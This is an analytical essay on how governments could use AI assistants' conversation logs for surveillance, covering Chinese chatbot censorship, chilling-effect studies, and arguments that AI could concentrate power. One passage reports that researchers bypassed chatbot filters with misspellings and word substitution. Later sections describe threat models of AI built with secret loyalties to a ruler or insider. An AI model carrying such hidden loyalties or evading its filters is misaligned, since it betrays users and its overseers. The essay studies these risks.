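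These laws may also reach foreign users. DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, read the privacy policies of ten Chinese AI services, Taiwan News reported. DeepSeek and Baidu's AI search store overseas users' data in China. Other services contract with foreign users through companies in places such as Singapore, but nine of the ten allow data sharing within the corporate group, so the data may still go to China. All ten say they comply with lawful government requests, which proves little by itself because OpenAI and Google say the same. The risk depends on how much the law lets a government ask for and whether anyone can refuse.

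#### The rules on humanlike assistants

China's separate rules for AI that imitates a personality and offers sustained emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them, citing extremist content, privacy leaks, addiction and harm to mental health. Companies must build in protection against addiction and check the identities of minors. The rules exempt customer service, workplace and study tools, provided they avoid emotional bonds, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026).

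Doubao and Qwen responded by withdrawing the features that let users design their own characters. Some users were upset because they had come to rely on these companions and had no easy way to save their conversations.

This could either reduce or increase surveillance. People confide in AI companions, so there may now be fewer intimate records for anyone to demand. But a company has to learn more about its users to tell which of them are children. Doubao told users that they could no longer view or recover the related data in the app after 15 October, which is not a promise to erase it from ByteDance's servers.

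### What five chatbots blocked and sent

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested some of these services from the outside. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship and put each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. In March 2025 a program typed every question into five chatbots on five occasions, while the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company.

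They found blocking at three points. Some services rejected a question before it reached the model. Others ran a web search and then stopped. In other cases, the model began to answer and a separate filter cut it off. When the team asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent their browser a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, and the screen then showed a warning about inappropriate content.

Filters on the questions were very consistent. When asked in Chinese, four of the five services always refused to discuss what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Filters on the answers were erratic, and of the 349 questions they caught, they blocked only 29 on all five attempts. The researchers eventually got past every filter by using misspellings or similar-sounding words, or by telling the assistant to substitute other words for sensitive terms.

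| Assistant | Company | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Data seen going to servers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | Baidu | 186 | The full question, sent as part of a check that the user is human |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | The chat itself, along with screen and language settings |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | None |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | User and session identifiers, language preference |
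| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Conversation identifiers, the user's country and IP address |

The study counted only visible blocking by filters, but a model can also learn in training to give the official line or avoid a subject. Doubao's low count therefore doesn't show that it is the most open of the five. The companies have all changed their services since the study, so the numbers may also be out of date.

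The labels Doubao and Qwen used matter more for surveillance than the counts do. Doubao gave conversations a hidden risk code from 0 to 13, and every blocked conversation had one of four codes. Qwen labelled the questions it did answer with topics such as "Politics", "Censorship" and "Core Socialist Values". These labels may only help the software decide what to show. But a company that stored them with users' accounts could list everyone who had asked about Tiananmen without rereading any conversations. Ablove and colleagues could not see whether any company stores them.

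A network test can be misleading on its own, because a server in America can forward what it receives. None of DeepSeek's traffic in the study went directly to a server in China, yet DSET found that the company stores overseas users' data there. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator announced that DeepSeek had been sending the text of Korean users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing, without the users' consent. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped. The researchers had noticed DeepSeek sending usage data to the same subsidiary, but establishing that prompts were going there too took a regulator with the power to question the company.

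### Tools that analyse data from elsewhere

The best evidence of AI in Chinese surveillance concerns systems that people don't confide in, which use a model to search or sort data already collected by cameras, phone companies and social networks. Much of the research on the subject, such as studies of police purchases of facial-recognition systems, is also about data that people never typed into an assistant.

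OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a surveillance tool. The pitches described a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, which was supposed to read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other networks, find calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and send the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also used ChatGPT to proofread claims that their reports had gone to embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

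Despite its name, the tool was not an assistant for the public. It did not run on OpenAI's models, and its code mostly referred to Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. OpenAI could therefore ban the accounts but could not switch off the tool. OpenAI did not know whether anyone had used the code.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published that October, describes two more proposals. One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would look for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked only for help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people in an undefined high-risk category were travelling. OpenAI could not confirm that anybody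 had built either system.

Other users tried to investigate individuals directly. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the account's source of funding or the organisers' names.

These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. OpenAI sees only officials and contractors who use a foreign chatbot for sensitive work, and those with access to good domestic models have little need to. The pitches may also be exaggerated. The cases are decent evidence of what people near the Chinese state want to buy or sell, but weak evidence of what the state has. OpenAI caught these users by reading their conversations, which shows that an AI company can discover its users' plans this way.

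In 2026 a security researcher found an online dashboard developed for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, to track foreigners. It looked like a demonstration version but contained real people's data. Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for *The Telegraph*, found her own entry, which included her passport number, workplace, a chart of her associates, and the 78 times cameras had recorded her at one junction. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly review by the group Human Rights in China, describes the dashboard and leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a company that sells internet-censorship equipment. Geedge is developing AI that estimates people's "political risk" from their internet activity, locations and phone records before they have done anything in public.

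An agency with such a system could add conversation logs to it, which would supply information about what people think that cameras and phone records lack. There is no public evidence that a Chinese agency has done so. The arrests in HRIC's review are for more visible acts. In 2025, for instance, police arrested 97 Tibetans for livestreams and videos in Tibetan on services such as Douyin, ByteDance's video app.

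### Public programmes in South Korea, Ukraine and Malta

Lee Jae-myung, who became president of South Korea in June 2025, campaigned on a promise of "AI for All". He wanted every citizen to have free access to a Korean AI service, partly to keep poorer people from falling behind and partly to make the country less dependent on American companies. That August, the science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. It dropped the Naver Cloud and NC AI teams in January 2026 after a first evaluation.

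At that stage the project was a subsidised competition between companies, with no single national assistant. Companies rather than a ministry would hold users' conversations, subject to South Korea's data-protection law. The regulator that investigated DeepSeek also enforces that law against domestic companies. One can reasonably expect more of it than of a Russian or Chinese regulator, though investigating a foreign company is easier than confronting a project favoured by South Korea's own president.

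Ukraine's ministry of digital transformation runs the country's assistant, Diia.AI, itself. It launched a test version in September 2025 on the website where Ukrainians already deal with the state. Users can ask about public services and get some of them within the chat, starting with an income certificate. The assistant initially ran on Google's Gemini model.

Formally, this is closer to a state-run assistant than Alisa or Doubao, because a ministry operates it and can connect a chat to a verified citizen. The subject matter limits the risk, since someone who asks for an income certificate tells the state little that the tax office doesn't already know. People can also easily refuse to use it, because the ordinary website and other assistants remain available. The risk would grow if people started telling it about their debts, illnesses and quarrels, or if the ministry turned it into a general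 companion.

Under a 2026 agreement with OpenAI, Malta's government offers a year of ChatGPT Plus to people who complete a free course about AI. The government would know who had signed up, but OpenAI keeps the conversations, which are covered by European data-protection law. To read them, the government would have to send OpenAI a request, as any other government would.

I would therefore judge the danger by who stores the conversations and whether a court, a regulator or the company can refuse an official access to them. Public funding is a poor guide. Malta is paying for access to an assistant but can't read the conversations, while the Chinese state can get access to conversations on Doubao, which a private company owns and the state did not have to build.

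### What outsiders cannot see

InterSecLab and Ablove's team could observe only the traffic between a user's device and the company, not what happened to a message after it arrived. If an FSB officer used SORM to copy a conversation from VK's servers, or the Chinese police requested one from ByteDance, neither the user's phone nor the researchers' equipment would show any sign of it.

VK can also change the settings for one person, so a lab's test account may have an ordinary configuration while a journalist's account has a more intrusive one. Researchers would need to examine the phones of people the state is interested in, preferably over a long period, but those people have good reasons not to hand over their phones.

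The lack of court cases is not very reassuring either. An agency that found a critic through his conversations with Alisa could then watch his public posts or send a bot to provoke him, and show the judge only the resulting evidence. His lawyer would never hear about the conversations. But there would also be no court cases if no one read the logs, so their absence isn't evidence that somebody does.

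We can learn from privacy policies and laws what a company may hand over and what a state may demand, but not how often this happens. The text of Section 702 was public for five years before Americans learned from Snowden's documents how the NSA was using it.

Leaks and carelessness have revealed more, but mostly about data other than chatbot conversations. The researcher who found the Zhangjiakou dashboard said it was surprisingly easy to get into. According to HRIC's description, it held identity photographs, camera sightings and travel records, but no chatbot conversations.

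## Studies of how surveillance affects behaviour and political control

Social scientists have measured some effects of older kinds of surveillance, though outsiders can't count how often security services read people's conversations with assistants. Some researchers have studied whether people censor themselves when they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Others have studied whether surveillance damages a society or helps its rulers stay in control.

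### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures

US courts have been sceptical of chilling effects. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who felt chilled by surveillance also had to show a specific harm, and in February 2013 it called fears about NSA surveillance too speculative to support a lawsuit. Four months later, Snowden's leaks created a natural experiment for researchers, because millions of people learned at about the same time that the NSA was collecting data from internet companies.

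In a survey described by Strategic Study India (2016), about a third of the American adults who had heard of the disclosures reported changing their internet or telephone habits, and 13 per cent said they avoided certain terms online. In a survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28 per cent of the members who replied said they had censored themselves. But people often misreport their own habits, and writers who were angry about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

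Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, added up the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects from a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb". He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, a method called an interrupted time series, and looked for a sudden drop in views or a change of slope.

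Views of the 48 articles immediately fell by more than 30 per cent. But wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 had drawn about a million readers a month to the article on Hamas, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month, so Penney repeated the analysis without that article. He also checked views of articles that nobody should be afraid to read.

| Articles | Change in views in June 2013 | Monthly trend |
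|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Down just under 25% | Rising before, falling after |
| 30 on terrorism that readers rated most sensitive | Down 26% | Rising before, falling after |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | Down 19% | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | Down about 2%, not significant | Falling before and after |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% | Rising before and after |

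Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its views that month, so the disclosures can explain a drop of only about 10 percentage points. Even that may be too high, because if views of the domestic-security articles also fell, the most sensitive terrorism articles did only seven points worse than those. Penney describes the domestic-security fall as statistically insignificant in his text, but his results table marks it as significant. It lost its significance when he corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, while the drop for the terrorism articles remained significant.

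The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism, so part of the later fall in views may just be due to fading interest. The page-view data also don't include where readers lived or whether they looked up the same subjects elsewhere. Penney's evidence for a modest chilling effect is fairly good, but his suggestion that it might be permanent is based on 14 months of data.

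### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Marthews and Tucker ran a similar test on 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Some terms came from the same government list. Others were embarrassing subjects suggested by a group at a start-up centre in Massachusetts, and the rest were Google's 50 most popular searches of 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get them into trouble with the US government or a friend.

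After the disclosures, searches for terms more likely than average to get someone in trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's index, which averaged 13 across all the terms. In the United States, they fell by just over three points. People in the other countries also searched less for terms that might embarrass them in front of a friend, but Americans did not. The researchers found no such changes around the same date in 2012, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

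The size of the effect is uncertain. Marthews and Tucker put it at roughly 10 per cent overall, whereas a year earlier Tucker had put the American fall at around 5 per cent, in a note published by Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Google publishes an index of each term's share of searches, not the number of searches, so nobody outside the company can say how many people stopped looking. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, accepted that there was a small but definite change but objected to press reports that Americans had "stopped" searching for forbidden words.

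The foreign result is odd because the terms people avoided included "eating disorder", which is of no obvious interest to the NSA. Perhaps people who feel watched become more careful about everything private, or perhaps something else changed in those countries that summer. Google also had few users in China and a small market share in South Korea, two of the ten countries, so its figures for them are a poor guide to what the public was doing.

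### A study that found almost nothing

In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch tracked Americans' searches on Microsoft's Bing and their use of privacy tools from May 2013 to January 2014. Privacy-related searches did not change significantly, either immediately or over the longer term. Use of Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10 per cent for a few weeks. The birth of Prince George in July 2013 drew far more searches than any term connected with Snowden's disclosures, including his name.

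Marthews and Tucker noted that Tor's worldwide use grew fivefold in the summer and autumn of 2013, which looks like a huge reaction to Snowden's disclosures. But Preibusch attributes a fourfold jump in September to criminals misusing the network. Researchers who compare behaviour before and after a single date can mistake the effect of one event for that of another.

Preibusch's null result is largely compatible with the other two studies. Preibusch measured whether people became more interested in privacy or adopted tools to protect it, while Penney's study and Marthews and Tucker's measured whether people avoided risky subjects. Avoiding a subject takes no effort or technical skill, so a person might well skip an article about car bombs and never install Tor. Together, the studies suggest that most people did nothing and a minority became a little more cautious about what they looked up.

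### Speaking in front of others

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a professor of journalism and new media, tested the "spiral of silence", a theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. According to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, she showed participants a Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, knowing that the government might be watching.

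Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes a study of 255 participants that used a fictional post. People who supported or tolerated government surveillance were less willing to comment if they held a minority opinion, and more willing if they agreed with the majority. Fisher (2016) highlighted the surprising finding that people who said they had "nothing to hide" held back most.

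The study is a small one of what people said they would do, and its result depends on splitting the participants by attitude, so another sample could easily give a different answer. But if the result is right, surveys that ask people whether surveillance bothers them will miss many of the people it silences.

### What people hold back from chatbots

There is little direct evidence of how surveillance affects what people tell chatbots. The donated ChatGPT histories described earlier show how much people disclose, but not what they chose not to type. The personal disclosures in WildChat suggest that some people share private information even when they know others will read it, but its users had agreed to this and presumably expected the readers to be researchers, not police.

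A better test would copy Penney's method. For example, many people learned that OpenAI employees sometimes read conversations when news outlets reported that the company had flagged the Tumbler Ridge killer's account. If the news made people more cautious, the share of chats about violence, drugs or suicidal thoughts should have fallen soon afterwards, while the share about cooking stayed the same. The AI companies are best placed to check, since they hold the logs and have software that sorts conversations by subject. They would have to distinguish people who became cautious from people who moved to another assistant.

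Even a good study of this kind would miss some of the harm. A person worried about surveillance might ask an AI assistant about a lump but leave out that he can't afford a doctor. The exchange would still be counted as a health conversation, but he would get worse advice.

### Informers in East Germany

The Snowden studies cover only months. The best evidence on effects that last decades comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, recruited ordinary people to report on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

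*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. The Stasi's district offices recruited with different intensity, so these counties could have quite different numbers of informers simply because of the border. A simple comparison between counties would mislead, because those with many informers might have had less trust to begin with, or the Stasi might have recruited more heavily where it expected opposition. The paper also uses an instrumental variable to separate the variation in informers that came from the Stasi's administration from the variation that might reflect local conditions.

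After reunification, people in East German counties with more informers per head trusted each other and institutions less. Lichter and colleagues also found lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment in these counties. An early draft, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also reported fewer patents and larger population losses. The later summary of the findings mentions neither, so these two results are probably less reliable.

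The design is persuasive, but its main weakness is that district officials controlled other things besides the Stasi. If a harsh district also had worse schools or factories, the border comparison would count the effects of those differences as effects of informers. It is also unclear when the damage to trust happened. Germany let people read their Stasi files in the early 1990s, and some discovered that a friend or spouse had informed on them, so part of the distrust might come from learning the details of the surveillance afterwards rather than from living under it.

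### Arrests and public spending in China

These studies measure how surveillance harms the people under it. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, asks what rulers gain from it. The paper starts from the problem that dictators don't know who their enemies are, because people who fear punishment hide their opinions.

Xu predicts that better surveillance will bring more targeted repression and fewer benefits for the general public. For example, a county of 500,000 people might include 500 who would organise an uprising if they saw a chance. If officials can't tell who the 500 are, one way to prevent an uprising is to keep everybody reasonably content with better roads, schools and clinics. This is expensive, because most of the money goes to people who were never going to rebel. If surveillance reveals the 500, officials can arrest or threaten them and spend less on everyone else.

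Xu studied Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing how a county changed after getting a system with how other counties changed over the same years. Counties with surveillance spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

That matches the theory, but other explanations are possible. The comparison is valid only if the counties would otherwise have developed similarly, and Beijing may have equipped some of them first because it already planned a crackdown there. More arrests could also mean the police were catching harmless people more efficiently. The fall in public goods is harder to explain that way, although a county that has just bought an expensive surveillance system may have less money for schools.

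Xu's result implies that surveillance can hurt people who are not arrested. A loyal citizen who never says anything political could still lose access to a clinic, because the government no longer needs to buy his goodwill.

### Facial recognition and later protests

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI helps a government suppress unrest. They combined records of protests in China with government purchasing contracts. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts.

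Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced protest, because a city that expects trouble may both buy more cameras and have more protests. Beraja and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the weather, since people are less likely to protest in conditions such as heavy rain. In places that had already bought more facial recognition, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the purchases suppressed later protests.

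Although the weather is close to random, cities did not decide at random whether to buy facial recognition. A city that bought it probably also hired more police and installed ordinary cameras, so this design cannot easily separate the effect of the software from that of other security measures. The protest records also come from a database built from news reports. If cities that invested in surveillance became better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if people protested as much as before.

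The paper's title refers to a cycle that MIT News also describes. Companies that sold facial recognition to the police went on to develop more new products, and better products in turn helped the government keep control. This challenges the idea that dictatorships must fall behind in technology because they stifle creativity, at least for technology that the police want to buy.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that digital surveillance can chill speech and identify opponents, but doubts that AI lets rulers predict and prevent dissent across a whole population. It argues that such systems swing between tightening and abrupt loosening, with China as its main example. *AI-tocracy* does not contradict that doubt about prediction. Beraja and colleagues found fewer protests after cities bought the technology, but this is far from showing that software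 can identify future protesters.

### From cameras and informers to private conversation

The search and Wikipedia studies are probably the closest match for AI assistants, because they also involve people alone, typing or looking up something private. If people learned that a government was reading their chats, a reasonable first guess is that they would ask 5 or 10 per cent fewer sensitive questions. The fall could be larger, since a conversation reveals more than a search, or smaller, since people who want useful advice have to explain their situation. Both estimates come mainly from democracies, where few people expected to be punished for reading Wikipedia. Russians or Uyghurs who know of someone imprisoned for a private message have much more reason to be careful.

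Stoycheff's experiment applies less well to AI assistants. Her participants had to imagine commenting in front of other Facebook users, but no other users are present when a person talks to ChatGPT, so there is no majority to fear.

The East German findings may not apply to AI assistants either. An informer was often someone the victim knew, which gave people a reason to distrust each other. People who discovered that the state had read their chats might instead blame the company or the government, and trust their neighbours as much as ever. A later chapter by Marthews and Tucker, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), discusses a related argument, that people react less to mass digital surveillance because it doesn't single them out. But the chapter notes that even East Germany kept files on only a little more than a third of its people, and a government with access to every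 log could cover far more. It might also create suspicion without informers. If a police officer repeats something a woman told only her sister and her assistant, she may well conclude that her sister told the police.

In theory, Xu's argument should apply strongly to conversation logs, because they sometimes record what people think, which Xu's dictator doesn't know. But people rarely made open political statements in the donated histories, and their votes were hard to guess. The logs would help officials find careless critics more than measure the opinions of the whole population.

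Chilling effects would also make this information worse, because critics who know that the state reads their chats stop criticising it there, and the government no longer knows who they are. A government therefore has to keep its access secret if it wants honest conversations, but let people find out if it wants them to be afraid. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a study of public attitudes to digital control, Guo and Kostka observe that authoritarian governments largely conceal their intrusive methods. Publicity can also backfire. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a theoretical model and finds that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also encourage dissent when citizens have access to public information.

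The facial-recognition result is the hardest to extend to AI assistants. Cameras identify people who have already joined a protest, and fear of being identified probably keeps others at home. Conversation logs would have to reveal who was going to protest, and whether they can is still untested. Logs might be more useful after a protest, when the police have already identified protesters by their faces and want to know which of them organised it.

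## Arguments that surveillance through AI could concentrate power

The Chinese officials who bought facial recognition were already in control. A larger worry is that AI could help a ruler, a faction or a company escape the courts, elections and rivals that normally hold it in check. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intimate records reveal what people intend to do, as well as what they have done.
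2. AI makes those records cheap to read.
3. A government can therefore find its opponents before they organise.
4. It needs fewer people to watch and punish them, so fewer people are in a position to refuse.
5. Whoever controls the system becomes very hard to remove from office.

The claim about cost has the best support, because it needs only simple arithmetic. The claims about reading intentions and finding opponents early have some evidence, mostly from other kinds of data. The claims about human helpers and removal from office are largely conjecture about AI that no government has yet deployed. The argument may still hold even if some of these claims are weak. For example, a government that can't predict protests can still frighten people, and a ruler with obedient generals may not need predictions.

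### Reading intentions

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagines AI that reads all the world's electronic communications and produces "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government", including people who have never said so. He means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run in millions of copies, which he thought might be only a year or two away.

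The models in the published experiments were far weaker and did poorly at guessing how Indian ChatGPT users voted. Better models will presumably guess more accurately, but no model can extract a fact that the text doesn't contain. For example, many people who will join a protest in a few months haven't decided to yet, so nothing they have written can contain that decision.

In some conversations, users come close to stating an intention. Suppose that on Thursday the man with the lump in his neck asks his assistant whether Saturday's march is legal, how many people will be there and whether his employer could sack him for going. His questions can show that he is undecided about going, which his phone's location can't.

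### A protest of a hundred people

A model from sociology shows why finding one wavering person early might matter so much. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join a riot before that person will. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police can't catch everyone, so cautious people have higher thresholds than bold ones. The same reasoning applies to peaceful protests in countries where protesting is dangerous.

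In a hypothetical crowd of a hundred people in a square, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be chanting before they join. The person with threshold 0 starts chanting, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are chanting.

Suppose the police visited the person with threshold 1 the night before and frightened him into staying at home. The first person still chants, but everyone else needs to see at least two protesters, so nobody joins. The protest ends with one person, although 98 others in the square would have joined a slightly bigger crowd.

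Granovetter writes the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people protesting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The protest stops growing when F(r) = r. In the full crowd, 1 per cent of people start, but 2 per cent have a threshold of 1 per cent or lower, so the protest grows. Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 per cent with a second person whose threshold is 2 per cent. Only 1 per cent of people now have a threshold of 1 per cent or lower, so the protest stops at 1 per cent.

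The size of the protest depends heavily on whom the police deter. If they deter the person with threshold 50, the 50 people with lower thresholds still join. Deterring one person at random would leave about 50 protesters on average, but police who knew everyone's threshold could reduce the protest to one person or none with a single visit.

### How fragile the example is

This result depends on the thresholds rising by one from each person to the next. Suppose people are angrier, so that two people have each threshold from 0 to 49. If the police deter one person with threshold 1, all 99 others still join. To prevent the protest, the police would have to find both of the people willing to start it. This kind of surveillance would therefore work best against a movement that would otherwise have barely succeeded.

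Granovetter also found that the big protest often fails even without police intervention. If a crowd of 100 gathers at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, it has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody willing to start. It has a further 14 per cent chance of including one person who starts but nobody willing to join a single rioter. About half of such crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, and a government that watched them fail might wrongly credit its surveillance.

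The model assumes that people are rational, that their thresholds stay fixed and that they can all see one another. Real crowds don't fit these assumptions neatly. Granovetter cites research that counted more than 1,850 separate incidents in the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles, over five days and a wide area. When he simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the crowd with evenly spread thresholds usually produced one rioter instead of a hundred.

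People also act on impulse, which makes protests harder to stop. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds in which each person joined a protest once enough others had. In crowds of 100, where people waited for 25 others on average, only a quarter of protests spread to nearly everyone. When people occasionally joined early or stayed out after enough others had joined, breaking the rule about 3 per cent of the time on average, the protests spread to everyone within 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 needed only 10 rounds, but groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

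If that is right, someone else in a large, angry crowd will probably take the place of anyone the police deter, while a small group of plotters is much more vulnerable. However, the simulation doesn't penalize people for joining too early. In a police state, someone who joins on impulse may be jailed before others join.

A person's threshold also depends on more than their opinions. Granovetter points out that two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, because it combines how much they want to join with how much they fear the consequences. The police therefore couldn't tell from a list of the government's critics which of them would join second. To work that out from conversation logs, a model would have to estimate people's courage as well as their politics, and no published experiment has tested whether it can.

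Surveillance may prevent protests even if the police identify no one. In the earlier example, the crowd's thresholds ran from 0 to 99. If learning that the government reads their chats raised each person's threshold by one, the instigator would wait for somebody else to start, and nobody would protest. The Chinese evidence that facial recognition reduced later protests fits this explanation as well as it fits the explanation that the police picked out organisers.

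### Hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran explained why protests against a repressive government can surprise everyone, including the protesters. People under such a government pretend to support it, which Kuran called preference falsification. Each critic sees neighbours who look loyal and concludes that resistance is hopeless. If a few people speak out, others discover that they are not alone, and a government that seemed secure can fall within weeks. Macy and Evtushenko cite Kuran's work among the explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse surprised people.

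The pretence also misleads the ruler, which is the problem Xu started from. A ruler who learned from private chats that discontent was spreading could respond before anyone protested, while the public still believed that everyone else was loyal. This seems to me the most plausible way conversation logs could strengthen a government, because it requires only a rough estimate of the public mood, not accurate predictions about individuals.

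Records of people's private views are also dangerous to the ruler. If a leak showed that most people privately opposed the government, it would encourage others to oppose it openly, as the first protesters do in Kuran's account.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Even after finding its opponents, a government has always needed other people to act against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence protects citizens even in dictatorships. States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. A government can't mistreat its soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Amodei similarly writes that today's autocracies are limited by how inhumane their helpers are willing to be.

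East Germany shows how much a government can depend on people willing to use force for it, even when it knows a great deal about its opponents. The Stasi had about 90,000 staff, as well as its informers, in a country of some 16 million people. Even so, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The authorities had police and troops ready but did not use them against the march, partly because local officials wanted to avoid bloodshed and partly because nobody in Berlin gave a clear order. The Soviet Union's refusal to intervene also mattered.

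The argument that AI could reduce a state's need for human helpers involves two claims, one about surveillance and one about enforcement. Cheap language models can already do much of the surveillance that once required people, such as the clerks who opened letters. Replacing the people who arrest, judge and guard prisoners would take capable robots, autonomous weapons and a state willing to rely on them.

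Replacing human analysts with AI could remove potential whistleblowers. The public learned about the NSA's telephone programme from a contractor who objected to what he saw. If software reads the communications, fewer people see anything they might object to. However, if a dozen engineers run the system, each of them has access to an enormous amount of material, and any one of them could leak it.

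*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes the argument furthest. They argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society, and that AI able to do those jobs might remove this limit on a leader's power. They describe three dangers. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others then trust and deploy. A small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy and hacking.

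Surveillance is a side issue in the paper, but the first two dangers apply to it directly. If the president told a human analyst to search private chats for political rivals, the analyst might call a lawyer or a journalist, but software built to obey the president would run the search. An assistant with a secret loyalty could pass certain users' conversations to an insider without the company's management knowing. Nobody has found a deployed assistant that does this.

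*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost and competition with other countries, and to become less dependent on their citizens as they do. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from the public and so have less reason to listen to it. In their account, a state with capable AI could also predict unrest and suppress it early. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice, drafting and enforcement until even they had little control. The outcome they fear most is a society in which no human is really in charge, rather than a dictatorship with an effective secret police.

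*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has improved quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but their conclusion also depends on governments handing over most of their work to AI, which governments have hardly begun to do.

### Removing a ruler

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. A ruler who wants to stay in office may therefore gain more from monitoring the conversations of generals and ministers than those of students.

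False alarms are also much less of a problem in a search among insiders. Suppose 5 of 500 senior officials are plotting, and a model flags 99 per cent of plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about five plotters and five innocent officials. The same model searching a whole country for 500 violent people was right about only one flagged person in a thousand. Even a model that was right 80 per cent of the time would flag four plotters and 99 other officials, few enough to watch if the ruler doesn't mind offending them.

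But generals planning a coup would expect surveillance, so they are unlikely to discuss their plans with Alisa. The ruler might learn more from indirect signs, such as an officer with no previous interest in constitutional law asking an assistant about the succession. Rulers have always spied on their colleagues, and many lost power anyway. I know of no evidence on whether conversation logs would be enough to keep them in power.

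In a democracy, a faction would have to get past elections, courts and the press, and blackmail is an old way to do that. In 1964 the FBI, which had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. King carried on with his work, but a judge or legislator with less courage might not. Conversation logs would supply blackmail material on far more people than the FBI could bug. Amodei worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that normally keep its security services from being used against the public.

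### An assistant that also steers

Unlike a wiretap, an AI assistant talks to the user, so whoever controls it can use what it has learned about the user to influence them. Amodei considers this more dangerous than propaganda on social media, and predicts that a much more powerful agent could get to know people over years and shape all their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect AI to find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently than today's recommendation algorithms.

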